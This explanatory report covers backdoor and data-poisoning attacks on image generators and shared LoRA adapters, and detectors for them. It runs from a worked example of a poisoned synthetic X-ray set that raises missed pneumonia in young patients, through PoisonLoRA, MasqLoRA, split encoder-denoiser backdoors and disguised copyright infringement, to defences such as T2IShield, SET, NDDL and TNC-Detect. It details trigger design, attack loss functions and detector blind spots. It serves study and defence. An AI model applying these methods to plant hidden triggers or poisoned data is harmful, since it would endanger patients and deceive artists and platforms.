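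An attacker could corrupt synthetic training data without changing any labels. A manipulated generator could sometimes produce images of lungs with signs of pneumonia when prompted for "15-year-old male, no finding". The developer would take the label from the prompt and unknowingly train the classifier to treat these signs as normal in young people.

Let p(x) be the probability that a young patient with X-ray x has pneumonia, as a classifier would learn it from clean data. If a share r of the young patients' X-rays that show pneumonia have the label "no finding", the classifier instead learns

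p′(x) = (1 − r) · p(x)

A classifier with an alarm threshold of τ now flags a case only if p(x) ≥ τ / (1 − r). With τ = 0.5 and r = 25%, the effective threshold for young patients rises from 0.50 to 0.67.

Suppose the clean classifier misses 150 of 1,000 young patients with pneumonia, and another 100 have scores between 0.50 and 0.67. The altered classifier misses all 250, so the miss rate for young patients rises from 15% to 25%. If the rate for older patients stays at 15% and young patients make up 6% of pneumonia cases, the overall miss rate rises only to 15.6%.

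The attack would need few pictures. In a set of 100,000 synthetic X-rays, 6,000 might show young patients, 2,000 of them with signs of pneumonia. The attacker would need the wrong label on 500 of those 2,000, or 0.5% of the set. RoentGen-v2's automatic filter would let them through, because it checks only whether a picture matches the age, sex and ethnicity in the prompt. Moroianu and colleagues measured how well the pictures matched the requested diseases, but they used this to choose a version of the model, not to reject individual pictures. The match was also imperfect (an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.88 for real X-rays), so a stricter filter would have to distinguish planted errors from ordinary ones.

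Real data would weaken the effect. If the developer added 2,000 correctly labelled real X-rays of young patients with pneumonia, r would fall to 12.5% and the effective threshold to 0.57. Training on real X-rays last, which worked best for RoentGen-v2, might weaken the effect further.

The formula also assumes that the classifier can recognise young patients and learns the planted probabilities exactly. The first assumption is reasonable, since classifiers can estimate age from X-rays fairly well, but the second is less safe. In the experiment by Kulkarni and colleagues, the miss rate for young patients was 4 percentage points below the overall rate when half of these patients' pneumonia labels were wrong, and 5 points above it when three quarters were wrong. An attacker might therefore need an r much larger than 25% to do serious harm.

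### What device regulators require

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including diagnostic software. Its main document on the subject, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, is a January 2025 draft marked "Not for Implementation". It was still not in force in October 2026, according to Blue Goat Cyber, a medical device security company. The draft recommends that manufacturers describe their data and validation, report how well the device works for different patient groups, and address threats such as data poisoning. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act contains binding cybersecurity requirements, but only for certain devices, mainly those that can connect to the internet.

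*FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports a dramatic increase in FDA questions about AI-specific security, including data poisoning, even for products that don't connect to the internet. The FDA has also recognised an industry report on the security of machine-learning devices, AAMI CR515:2025.

Poisoned data can also enter through later updates. The National Law Review reports that the FDA issued final guidance in August 2025 on plans that let manufacturers have certain changes to an AI device authorised in advance. Under an authorised plan, a manufacturer could retrain a classifier without a new submission for each update. The plan must explain how the manufacturer will manage new data and test the updated device, so its protection against a manipulated generator depends on how specific those tests are.

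The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires clinical evidence, risk management and protection against unauthorised access. For most diagnostic software, an independent certifier, called a notified body, checks that these requirements are met before the software is sold. The regulation has no specific rules on synthetic training data or data poisoning.

The EU's AI Act is more explicit. As adopted in 2024, it requires developers of high-risk systems, including most diagnostic AI, to document where their data came from, examine it for bias and guard against poisoned data and manipulated pre-trained components. These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. Neither the American nor the European rules prohibit synthetic training data, and neither appears to require a manufacturer to test the generator itself for hidden behaviour.

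### Whether clinical validation would find the fault

Testing the classifier on real patients' X-rays would probably catch the kind of sabotage that Jin and Li produced, because it makes the classifier noticeably less accurate. Such testing would probably miss a backdoor with an artificial trigger, even if it were repeated at ten hospitals, because ordinary patients' X-rays don't contain the trigger.

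Whether a study detects a planted correlation depends on which patients it includes. Suppose a study of the classifier in the worked example includes 1,000 patients with pneumonia. Chance alone can move the overall miss rate by about two percentage points in either direction, so a rise from 15% to 15.6% would go unnoticed. Only about 60 of these patients would be under 20, and the altered classifier would miss around 15 of them instead of nine. By the formula used earlier for logos, a study would need about 247 young patients and as many older ones to reliably tell a miss rate of 25% from one of 15%. Since young patients make up only 6% of cases, the study would need over 4,000 pneumonia patients to include that many, unless it recruited young people specifically.

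Testing at other hospitals can also miss a planted bias if the test data doesn't include the targeted group. Kulkarni and colleagues tested their altered classifiers on two large outside collections with more than 190,000 X-rays each. The bias against patients aged 60 to 80 showed up in both, but the bias against patients under 20 did not, because the collections contained no children. Kulkarni and colleagues also warn that AUROC can mask such bias, so a study should report missed diagnoses separately for each group.

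Edited X-rays could partly make up for patients missing from the test data. *RoentMod* presents a tool that adds a chosen abnormality to a real X-ray while keeping the rest of the patient's anatomy, and uses it to test whether classifiers respond to irrelevant features. A tester could add the same signs of pneumonia to healthy X-rays of younger and older patients and compare how much the classifier's score rises in each group. But RoentMod is built on RoentGen, so a manipulation in RoentGen could also affect the test. The tester should use a generator from a different source than the one that produced the training data.

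A developer can also train a second classifier only on real X-rays and compare the two on the same patients. Among the 60 young patients in the worked example, the second classifier would detect about six cases that the altered one misses. If the altered classifier detected no cases that the second one misses, a result this one-sided would have about a 3% probability of occurring by chance. In practice, two classifiers also disagree for harmless reasons, particularly when one has far less training data, so the developer would need more than 60 young patients to be confident.

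## Shared add-on files and copyright in the creative industries

Illustrators who want a particular style or character can add adapters from Civitai, or its Chinese counterpart Liblib, to an open-weight base model. One adapter might add the look of an oil painting and another a character's face. The files are often 2 to 200 megabytes. On Civitai, each comes with a recommended strength α, typically between 0 (no effect) and 1 (full effect), and one or more trigger words that call up its style. Since adapters openly use trigger words, an artist has no reason to be suspicious when an odd word changes the picture.

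Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Customization under Fire* that users choose adapters by their preview pictures, descriptions and ratings, and have no practical way to check the file itself. The adapter's creator picks the prompts for the preview pictures, so the previews show only what the adapter does with those prompts. Ratings are also limited, because users can judge only the pictures they made.

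A Civitai engineer said that the company trained 868,069 adapters in one month on hardware from Runpod, which rents out computing power. The figure comes from a customer case study on Runpod's marketing page, and many of those adapters may never have had a second user. Chen and colleagues also counted 261 new adapters on Liblib for Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone between July and August 2025. The most popular adapters have hundreds of thousands of downloads, and some have millions.

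### PoisonLoRA: a familiar style with something extra

Chen and colleagues describe an attack they call PoisonLoRA, in which someone copies a popular adapter, often a paid one, and gives away a version that produces the same style but also contains hidden behaviour. They tested two kinds of hidden behaviour.

Concept hijacking links an everyday word to content the attacker wants to spread. The victims are users who happen to type the word. In one test, the word "sportswear" made a Nike logo appear. In another, an ordinary word produced a picture containing a link to a fake website.

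Task injection gives an adapter a hidden ability to make forbidden pictures, which in the tests were sexual or bloody. Making them requires a secret key that only the attacker, or someone who bought the key, would type. An artist who uses the adapter for its style would probably never see these pictures. A company that builds the adapter into a public avatar generator faces a greater risk, because anyone with the key could use its service to make them.

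For concept hijacking, the new adapter learns to imitate the original on ordinary prompts and to connect the chosen word with the logo. This took fewer than 20 pictures and 17 to 25 minutes. Task injection needs no pictures and took 17 seconds. It edits the adapter's cross-attention matrices, much as EvilEdit does with a whole model.

Users often run an adapter on a different base model from the one it was made for, or change its strength. Chen and colleagues prepared the hidden behaviour for this by training against small disturbances:

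min over Δ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + α(Δ + δ)) ]

- θ stands for the base model's parameters and Δ for the adapter's.
- δ is a disturbance of the adapter, and ρ is its maximum size.
- L is an error that is low when both the advertised style and the hidden behaviour work.

At each step, the training program estimates which small disturbance would do the most damage and adjusts the adapter to work despite it. Changing the base model has roughly the same effect as such a disturbance, so an adapter trained this way should still work with a different base model.

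The experiments used seven popular adapters and eight base models. Each row of the table covers five adapters, with 500 pictures per adapter in the laboratory and 100 on Civitai's image generator.

| What the attacker planted | Success in the laboratory | Success on Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Link to a fake website | 86–98% | 85–100% |
| Brand logo | 91–96% | 96–100% |
| Sexual images | 85–99% | not tested |
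| Bloody images | 90–100% | not tested |

The logo appeared in 4% of pictures made with clean adapters. Older poisoning methods, applied to an adapter with 50 training pictures, reached at most 7.4%, compared with 97.2% for PoisonLoRA. Most of those older methods were designed for whole models and much larger datasets, so this is weak evidence about how well they work in their usual setting.

People also found the altered adapters' pictures about as attractive as the originals'. When comparing the two, they preferred the altered adapter's picture in 40–60% of cases, depending on the adapter.

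The claim that the hidden behaviour almost never appears by accident is less convincing for logos. On Civitai, prompts without the chosen word produced the logo 4–9 percentage points more often than they did with the clean adapter, and up to 24 points more often with one of the five schedulers tested. A logo in more than nine out of ten sportswear pictures would also attract attention, so a careful advertiser would want a lower rate, which the experiments did not try to achieve.

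Chen and colleagues uploaded altered adapters privately to Civitai and Liblib, and the platforms' checks did not flag them. They then deleted the files and reported the problem to both companies, which acknowledged the report but announced no specific plans. In a pilot, look-alike versions of popular adapters gained more than 100 downloads within 24 hours. These copies were presumably harmless, since the researchers say no altered file was public. The pilot suggests that a stranger's copy can gain users quickly, although Chen and colleagues rightly don't treat it as an estimate of how far an attack would spread.

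### What survives when artists mix adapters

The researchers made all the altered adapters with one base model, DreamShaper. When they used the adapters with three other base models from Civitai, the logo still appeared in 94–99% of pictures and the link in 94–100%. The hidden behaviour therefore doesn't require the user to choose the attacker's base model, at least among these relatives of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

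Artists also merge several adapters into one and upload the result. To imitate this, Chen and colleagues merged an altered adapter with a clean one, then merged the result with another, and so on for up to five merges. The logo and the link appeared in all 100 pictures at every stage they report. They mention more than five merges in their abstract but publish results only for up to five.

These results probably depend on how people merge adapters. If each merge averaged two adapters, the altered one would keep half its strength after one merge and 1/32 after five. In a separate test with one adapter, three of the four attacks went from almost no success at half strength to over 90% at full strength, so the five merges presumably added the adapters together at full strength. Averaging adapters would weaken the hidden behaviour, but it would also weaken the style the user downloaded the adapter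 for.

The relative strength of the adapters also affects how often the link to the fake website appears. When the two were merged at equal strength, the link appeared in 97.6% of pictures if the prompt included the altered adapter's style word, and in 74.0% if it included only the clean adapter's. When the clean adapter was one and a half times as strong as the altered one, these rates fell to 75.2% and 21.8%.

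The person who uploads a merged adapter may be a reputable artist who does not know about the hidden behaviour. Users would then trust the file because of that artist, even though someone else introduced the behaviour several merges earlier.

### Hiding a backdoor behind an ordinary phrase

The idea of using personalisation as an attack is older than PoisonLoRA. In *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2023) used methods such as DreamBooth but paired the caption "[V] dog", where "[V]" is the identifier, with pictures of something else, such as a pink backpack. The model then drew the backpack when someone asked for "[V] dog". The attack needed only a few pictures, or even one, and several minutes of training. It can target a specific person, such as a president, as well as the general category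 "a person".

The backdoor's reliability depends on which component learns the new meaning. If the attacker adds a new entry to the text encoder's dictionary, the backdoor stays inactive unless the prompt contains that entry. If the attacker instead retrains the denoiser to give existing words a new meaning, the old and new meanings conflict, and the model sometimes draws a dog and sometimes the backpack.

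Huang and colleagues altered a model that the victim would have to download in full. An adapter is easier to distribute but has less capacity to learn conflicting associations. In *When LoRA Betrays*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an adapter that draws a car for "car" and a cat for "cool car". Ordinary training on a mixture of car and cat pictures succeeded only 5.4% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5, because the two phrases have similar encoder outputs and the adapter can make only fairly simple corrections.

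Their solution, MasqLoRA, changes the meaning of the trigger word directly. Alongside the usual denoising error, it reduces this quantity:

L = (1 − s_p)² + (1 + s_n)²

s_p is the cosine similarity between the encoder's outputs for the trigger and the target, "cat", and s_n is the similarity between the trigger and the original subject, "car". The first part pulls the trigger towards the cat, and the second pushes it away from the car. Training also gives extra weight to the noisiest denoising steps for the cat pictures, because those steps determine the overall shape.

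The success rate rose to 99.8% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.6% on SDXL, averaged over three targets (a cat, a dog and a plane). Pictures for ordinary prompts matched their text almost as well as with a clean adapter, with a CLIP score of 31.4 compared with 32.4 on Stable Diffusion 1.5. With adapters for artistic styles, adding the phrase "high-quality" to the prompt produced disturbing or sexual pictures 75–88% of the time.

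Lyu and colleagues also loaded several altered adapters at once. With four object adapters, the success rate was still 91.6%, but the CLIP score for ordinary prompts fell from 31.2 to 27.3. With four style adapters, the success rate fell from 81.4% to 65.5% and the CLIP score from 30.6 to 23.4. An artist who combines several of these adapters might therefore notice that the pictures follow the prompt less well, without suspecting a backdoor.

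The experiment matters mainly because the trigger is a phrase that people type without thinking. A user who asks for a cool car and gets a cat will notice, but the same method could presumably link the phrase to a particular make of car.

### Hidden behaviour in two separate files

Some users also choose the text encoder and the denoiser separately, for instance an encoder that handles anime vocabulary and a denoiser with a particular style. Jiang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models*, split a backdoor between these two components. The altered encoder responds to the trigger by putting an unusual mark in its output, and the altered denoiser reacts to that mark. The backdoor works only if the user combines both files, because a normal denoiser largely ignores the mark and a normal encoder never produces it.

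In tests with Stable Diffusion 1.4, the trigger produced pictures in the style of Van Gogh about 94% of the time. The attack could also force one particular image to appear, and did so across nine combinations of encoders and denoisers. Three case studies were closer to real abuses:

- "Electric car" produced a car with a Tesla logo in 94% of pictures.
- "Doctor" produced a white doctor in 97%.
- "Dog" produced violent or bloody content in 98%.

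GPT-4o judged only 100 pictures for each figure. The intended bias was towards white male doctors, but GPT-4o was asked only about skin colour, so the 97% doesn't measure the doctors' sex. Jiang and colleagues give no matching percentages for the clean model, although their sample pictures from it show more varied doctors and cars without logos. Clean models produce many white doctors too, so the size of the increase is unclear.

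A platform that tests each file separately could miss this backdoor. With 100 encoders and 100 denoisers, it would have to test 10,000 pairs instead of 200 files. Requiring both altered files also means that the backdoor affects fewer users. If 5% of users choose the altered encoder and 5% independently choose the altered denoiser, only 0.25% will have both. The backdoor is therefore better suited to targeting a particular studio whose components the attacker knows than to reaching as many people as possible.

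### Copying a work without showing it to the model

A studio may worry more about a model reproducing somebody else's artwork than about logos. Two attacks from 2024 show why checking the training pictures for protected works, the obvious precaution, may not be enough.

*The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* (2024) presents SilentBadDiffusion, an attack that spreads the parts of a copyrighted picture over many training images. Suppose the picture is a poster of a fox in a patterned coat, holding an unusual lantern in front of a crooked tower. One training image could show the fox in a street, another the lantern on a kitchen table and a third the tower in a field. Each has an accurate caption, and none looks much like the poster. But the model learns every part in detail, and a prompt that describes them all can make it reassemble the poster. Stronger models are better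 at combining parts, which makes them easier to attack this way.

The tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4 used Pokémon pictures and images made with Midjourney as the works to copy. Planted images made up 5%, 10% or 15% of the training data, and higher shares led to more copies and an earlier first copy. The attack still worked when the researchers enlarged the clean dataset to 60,000 pictures and kept the number of planted images at 120, about 0.2% of the total. As with Nightshade, the planted share of the whole dataset is a poor measure of the danger.

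A studio is unlikely to type the full description of the poster by accident, but the attacker may not need it to. An unscrupulous copyright owner could plant the pieces, enter the prompt and accuse the model's developer of copying. An honest artist could also generate the protected work by using a prompt shared online as a recipe for a fashionable style.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Disguised Copyright Infringement of Latent Diffusion Models*, hide the whole work in a picture that looks completely different. Their method exploits the fact that the denoiser trains on the compressed version E(x) of a picture x, not on the picture itself. The attacker therefore starts with a harmless picture and alters it until

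E(x_disguise) ≈ E(x_work)

A person sees the harmless picture, but the denoiser trains on almost the same numbers as if someone had included the protected work.

An auditor can also use this compression to check for disguised pictures, by compressing each training picture and decoding it again. An ordinary picture comes back nearly unchanged, while a disguised one comes back looking more like the hidden work. The test takes little computation per image, but the auditor needs access to the training data and must use the same image encoder as the model. The test would not expose SilentBadDiffusion, because its training images contain what they appear to contain.

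A dishonest developer could use disguises to train a model on works it had no permission to use, then show auditors a dataset that doesn't contain those works. In American copyright cases, plaintiffs often have to show that the defendant had access to their work, and a search of this dataset would find no copy. Lu and colleagues therefore propose a broader concept, "acknowledgment", to cover such indirect access. They are computer scientists, and courts have no obligation to adopt their proposal.

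### What a studio promises, and who pays if it is wrong

Contracts for illustration, games and film often require the studio to warrant that its work is original and doesn't infringe anyone's rights. If a picture turns out to be a copy, the client can usually claim its losses from the studio, even if the studio acted in good faith. An artist who copies a protected work without realising it can also be liable to the copyright owner. In the United States, a court can award $750 to $30,000 per work without proof of actual loss. It can reduce this to as little as $200 for an innocent infringer, or increase it to as much as $150,000 for a wilful one.

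Copyright doesn't normally forbid a work created independently, even if it resembles an earlier one. A studio whose artist had never seen the poster might try this defence. But if the model learned from the poster, even in pieces or in a disguised form, the owner can argue that the copying took place through the model. It is unclear how far courts will accept this argument, and a studio that knows nothing about the training data will find it hard to answer.

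Some providers offer an indemnity, a promise to pay legal costs and damages if someone sues a customer over the output. Adobe, Getty Images, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI all announced indemnities in 2023. The terms differ and change, but they have usually covered certain products and paying business customers, and excluded people who deliberately tried to copy a work. Microsoft required customers to keep its safety filters switched on. OpenAI's business terms excluded output that the customer had modified or combined with other companies' products.

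These exclusions matter to a studio because artists routinely edit generated pictures and combine them with other material. OpenAI's terms also excluded trademark claims about the use of output in trade, the kind of claim a planted logo would cause. An indemnity usually doesn't pay for a delayed release or a lost client either.

If outsiders poisoned a hosted model and the studio used it normally, an indemnity for copyright claims would probably still apply, because it generally depends on the output and the customer's conduct, not on why the model produced a copy. A studio that combines an open-weight model with five adapters itself has no comparable protection to back the promise it makes to its client. Stable Diffusion's open licences provide the model "as is", without warranties, and an adapter's author may be known only by a username.

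A studio can reduce the risk of delivering copied work by searching for existing pictures that resemble its finished images. This is more useful than inspecting training data it can't obtain, and it works whether a copy results from sabotage or memorisation. But a search finds only indexed works, and it may miss a copied character in a new pose. The studio can also ask the client to accept a warranty limited to what the studio knows, and tell the client which models and adapters it used.

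### Why artists share adapters, and why some poison their pictures

A ban on shared adapters would hurt small studios badly, because an adapter lets an illustrator keep a character consistent without paying to train a whole model. Open files also made most of the research in this section possible.

Sharing an adapter can harm artists even when nobody has tampered with the file. Two of the seven adapters in the PoisonLoRA experiments are named after the illustrators Clyde Caldwell and Artem Chebokha, whose styles they imitate. Copyright generally doesn't protect a style, but an adapter trained on an artist's pictures may also reproduce parts of particular works, which creates a copyright risk for any studio that uses it.

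Some artists respond by poisoning their pictures with Nightshade. This resembles an attack, but the artists alter only their own work, and developers can avoid the effect by not training on it. Someone who uploads a manipulated adapter, by contrast, invites people to install it. Nightshade can still affect people who didn't take the artists' pictures. If someone trains an adapter on poisoned pictures and shares it, an illustrator who downloads it gets faulty results too.

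### Whether platforms can review or repair adapters

Chen and colleagues recommend that platforms test how adapters behave, trace the history of merged files and scan the parameters for signs of tampering. They trained one such scanner, PEFTGuard, on 200 clean and 200 altered adapters. In its best configurations, it found all 50 altered adapters in the test but also flagged 16 of 50 clean ones. When the altered adapters had targets it hadn't seen in training, it still found all 50 but flagged 22 clean ones.

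False alarms are therefore the main difficulty in these results. If 44% of clean adapters raised an alarm, Liblib would have had to investigate about 115 of its 261 new adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5. That might be manageable if a program generated test pictures for each one. At the same rate, 868,069 adapters would raise about 382,000 alarms. An attacker could also design a file to mislead the scanner.

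Lyu and colleagues suggest checking an adapter for unusual changes in the meaning of phrases. A reviewer measures how similar "car" and "cool car" are in the base model, then loads the adapter and measures again. A normal adapter changes the similarity slightly, whereas MasqLoRA reduced it sharply. The test takes little compute and doesn't require generating images, but the reviewer has to test the right phrase, so it is better suited to finding triggers that are common adjectives than secret keys. They demonstrated it on Stable Diffusion 1.5 but did not report how often it would wrongly flag a clean adapter.

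A platform could also edit adapters before releasing them. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAShield*, developed a method for this under the same lead researcher as PoisonLoRA. An adapter's owner names something that the adapter should never draw, such as nudity in pictures based on the owner's own face. A language model supplies synonyms and opposites. The program then changes the adapter so that prompts for the unwanted concept have the effect of prompts for its opposite, while keeping the other changes small:

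L = ‖c_t(W₀ + αΔ′) − c(W₀ + αΔ)‖² + η‖Δ′ − Δ‖²

W₀ is a weight matrix of the base model, Δ is the original adapter's correction to it, and Δ′ is the edited correction. The text encoder outputs c_t for the unwanted concept and c for the safe replacement. The parameter η sets how strongly the program preserves the adapter's other abilities. As in PoisonLoRA, the program also trains against small disturbances so that the edit covers related wordings.

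In tests with two style adapters and three base models, editing the adapters lowered nudity-detector scores from 0.28–0.74 to 0.02–0.13. Ordinary prompts worked about as well as before. The protection also remained effective when the researchers combined the edited adapter with other adapters, one at a time. Each edit took about 14 seconds, so a platform could process 868,069 adapters a month with about five graphics processors running continuously.

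LoRAShield addresses a different danger from PoisonLoRA. It protects an honest owner from people who misuse a downloaded adapter, and it relies on the owner to tell the platform what to block, which a malicious uploader would not do. Even if the platform blocked nudity in every adapter, a secret key that leads to the same pictures might still work, because the edit changes the response to the forbidden words and is meant to leave everything else unchanged. Neither study tested this combination. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that a determined person could train a new adapter on pictures made with the protected one.

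A studio with enough artwork of its own can avoid strangers' adapters by training one itself. In the PoisonLoRA experiments, training an ordinary adapter took about five minutes, which is little compared with the work of drawing the pictures. The studio would know who made every image used to train the adapter, so it would have better grounds for any warranty it gave a client, although it would still have to trust the base model.

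## Detecting and removing hidden behaviour

PEFTGuard, the adapter scanner described above, checks a file's parameters for signs of tampering. Most defences for image models instead monitor how the model processes a prompt, and some then repair the model. Nearly all of these defences are designed to detect backdoors, so they work only if the manipulation has a trigger.

### Checking prompts as they are used

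Cross-attention gives every token of the prompt its own map of the parts of the picture it influences, and these maps normally differ from word to word. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T2IShield*, found that a trigger disrupts this pattern. It overrides the other words to produce the attacker's picture, and their maps come to resemble its own. The simpler of their two tests measures how much the maps differ from one another:

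F = (1/L) · Σ ‖M_i − M̄‖

L is the number of tokens, M_i is the map for token i averaged over 50 denoising steps, and M̄ is the average of all the maps. The first test flags a prompt if the value is below 2.5. The second test examines how the maps vary together and learns to distinguish ordinary from triggered prompts using 3,000 examples of each. A defender facing an unknown attack would not have examples of triggered prompts, although this test also worked on triggers not in its training data.

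The researchers tried both tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4 against two attacks, Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion. VillanDiffusion makes a word such as "latte" produce one fixed picture. The second test reached an F1 score of 88.9%. F1 combines recall, the share of triggered prompts that raise an alarm, with precision, the share of alarms that are correct. The test needs access to the model's internal values but adds only about 12 milliseconds to image generation.

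The tests raised many false alarms, which the F1 score does not show. On VillanDiffusion, the simpler test caught 95.8% of triggered prompts, but only 66.1% of its alarms were correct. With equal numbers of triggered and ordinary prompts, that means about half of the ordinary prompts raised an alarm, compared with about a quarter for the second test.

The signal also depends on the attacker's goal. Lin and colleagues saw it clearly in VillanDiffusion but not in EvilEdit, which replaces one object and leaves the other words' maps distinct.

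Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, compared T2IShield with several later detectors on altered versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Two of these use quite different signals:

- UFID needs only the finished pictures. It makes several variants of a prompt, generates a picture for each and measures how similar the pictures are. If they hardly change when the wording does, a trigger may be controlling them. A small set of clean prompts determines how much similarity is normal.
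- NaviT2I masks the prompt's tokens one at a time and measures how much the activity of the model's neurons changes at the start of denoising. It allows for meaning, since removing "cat" should matter more than removing "the". A token with an unusually large effect raises an alarm. This requires access to the neurons, and longer prompts take more work.

The researchers' own method, SET, disturbs the model on purpose. It multiplies the attention scores S = QKᵀ/√d by a factor λ before the softmax:

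R_λ = softmax(λS) · V

With λ = 1 the model works normally. A small λ spreads attention more evenly over the tokens, and a large λ concentrates it on the strongest ones. SET sets λ to 0.2, 0.3, 7, 10 and 20 and records how far the result moves from R₁ in several layers during the first five denoising steps. A small network learns the normal range of these movements from 1,000 clean prompts, and SET flags any prompt whose movements fall too far outside it.

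In the mathematical argument for SET, the average squared movement is approximately Γ(λ − 1)² when λ is close to 1. If Γ differs between ordinary and triggered prompts, the two can be told apart on average. The proof assumes that Γ differs, so the evidence for SET comes from the experiments.

The table gives each detector's AUROC, as a percentage, for telling triggered prompts from ordinary ones. Random guessing would score 50%. DAA-S, another of the compared methods, tracks how the attention maps change from step to step.

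| Detector | Rickrolling | VillanDiffusion | BadT2I | EvilEdit | IBA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, simple test | 99.9 | 73.3 | 72.3 | 36.3 | 40.9 | 64.5 |
| T2IShield, second test | 99.9 | 96.1 | 99.8 | 45.0 | 5.5 | 69.3 |
| UFID | 37.4 | 99.9 | 28.7 | 49.0 | 13.7 | 45.7 |
| NaviT2I | 99.9 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 70.8 | 54.9 | 85.0 |
| DAA-S | 96.0 | 82.0 | 97.3 | 76.6 | 78.3 | 86.0 |
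| SET | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.9 | 83.4 | 92.9 | 95.1 |

Some attacks, such as IBA, weaken the signals that most of these detectors rely on. UFID works well only on VillanDiffusion, the attack that always returns the same picture.

SET has the best average AUROC, but this measure doesn't depend on where the defender sets the alarm threshold. At its own threshold, SET classified only about 65% of prompts correctly for EvilEdit and IBA. In the EvilEdit test, all the triggered prompts were about cats and most of the ordinary ones presumably were not, so the subject alone could have helped a detector tell them apart.

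SET is also sensitive to its settings. Its average AUROC fell from 95.1% to 44.5% with 1,200 clean prompts instead of 1,000, and to 68.3% with seven denoising steps instead of five. A defender who doesn't know the attack has no triggered prompts for finding the right settings. Li and colleagues don't report a running time, but one normal run and five disturbed runs, at five steps each, take about 30 denoising steps.

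### Learning what normal denoising looks like

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, detect backdoors without choosing one suspicious signal in advance. Their method, NDDL, summarises the attention maps, the unfinished picture and the predicted noise at each denoising step as a list of numbers. A small network learns from clean prompts to predict the next step's list from the current one. NDDL flags a prompt if the predictions are badly wrong during any short stretch of the process.

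Suppose F_t is the normal rule that leads from one step to the next. A trigger adds a disturbance δ_t:

ordinary prompt: r_(t+1) = F_t(r_t)

triggered prompt: r_(t+1) = F_t(r_t) + δ_t

If the network's own error is at most η_t, its prediction is off by at most η_t for an ordinary prompt and by at least ‖δ_t‖ − η_t for a triggered one, where δ_t is the disturbance caused by the trigger. The two ranges can't overlap if ‖δ_t‖ is more than 2η_t. A subtle enough backdoor could stay below that limit.

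The researchers tested 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 triggered prompts per attack. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each method classified correctly on Stable Diffusion 1.5. STEBA is a faster way to plant a backdoor, and STEDF is a detector that looks for unusual patterns across the model's layers and denoising steps.

| Detector | BadT2I | EvilEdit | MasqLoRA | Rickrolling | STEBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
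| UFID | 71.5 | 62.5 | 68.1 | 62.0 | 52.7 |
| T2IShield | 84.8 | 85.3 | 81.3 | 85.5 | 73.3 |
| NaviT2I | 96.3 | 94.8 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 79.8 |
| STEDF | 99.3 | 98.0 | 97.5 | 96.2 | 89.3 |
| NDDL | 99.0 | 98.5 | 98.2 | 98.2 | 96.8 |

On Stable Diffusion XL, NDDL was right for 97–99% of prompts. In smaller tests on two models with transformer denoisers, it was right for 91.2% of prompts on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 92.3% on PixArt-α. In a test with BadT2I, it scored 99% when it combined all three kinds of information, but only 63.5% with attention maps alone, 59.5% with the unfinished picture alone and 58.7% with the predicted noise alone.

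NDDL needs full access to the model but doesn't need examples of an attack. It worked best on steps 16 to 30 out of 50, so the picture may be more than half finished before NDDL gives a result. Li and colleagues don't report how long a check takes.

### Checking a provider's noise logs

A company that sells access to an image model may refuse to let an auditor see its parameters. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, propose a compromise in which the provider hands over only the noise that the denoiser predicted at each step. Their detector, TNC-Detect, computes a quantity called temporal noise consistency:

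TNC_t = average squared difference between the noise predictions at steps t and t − 1

For ordinary prompts, TNC_t follows a stable curve. A trigger disrupts the generation process and makes the curve jump at certain steps. The provider also supplies logs for about 500 clean prompts, and the auditor uses them to calculate the mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t at each step. The auditor flags a prompt if TNC_t exceeds μ_t + k_t·σ_t at any step checked.

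The multiplier k_t varies between 2.5 and 6 because a single limit works poorly. A normally distributed value exceeds a limit of three standard deviations by chance only 0.13% of the time, but over 30 independent steps this would cause false alarms for about 4% of clean prompts. TNC-Detect therefore uses a looser limit at the later, more stable steps, where most of these false alarms occur, and a tighter one at the early steps.

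On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the method classified 86.1% of prompts correctly over five attacks, compared with 75.1% for NaviT2I. It did best on VillanDiffusion (96.2%) and worst on EvilEdit (74.4%) and a backdoor planted with DreamBooth (74.9%). It averaged 78.5% over four attacks on Stable Diffusion XL. On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, it averaged 81.1% over two versions of BadT2I, while NaviT2I did no better than chance.

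The model makes the noise predictions anyway, so the calculation adds almost no computation. In the same study, T2IShield needed 50 denoising steps per check, UFID 200, NaviT2I seven and TNC-Detect about eight. But the auditor needs a separate baseline for each guidance strength, which controls how closely the picture follows the prompt. Accuracy dropped sharply when the baseline was wrong.

TNC-Detect checks one prompt at a time, so it can't certify a whole model. An auditor who tests 10,000 prompts without the trigger will find nothing, however good the detector is. BadBone, an attack demonstrated on image classifiers, stays dormant until someone customizes the model, so a clean result for the base model wouldn't cover versions made from it.

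### Why results from different studies don't compare

A detector's measured performance can vary widely between studies. T2IShield's second test classified 97.0% of prompts correctly for BadT2I in the SET study and 50.9% for the one-token version in the TNC-Detect study, both on Stable Diffusion 1.4. NaviT2I's AUROC against EvilEdit was 70.8% in the SET study, 74.8% in the TNC-Detect study and 95.5% in the NDDL study, which used version 1.5. Ranking methods by their best published figures would therefore be meaningless.

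BackdoorDM, the benchmark by Lin and colleagues, shows that the measured success rate of a backdoor attack can depend heavily on how it is evaluated. They planted an EvilEdit backdoor that turns dogs into cats and measured its success in two ways. The rate was 37.1% with an image classifier that assigns each picture a single label, and 61.1% with GPT-4o, which was asked whether the intended object was present. A summary saying only that a defence "halves the success rate" could therefore mean a remaining rate of about 19% or 31%, depending on the evaluation method.

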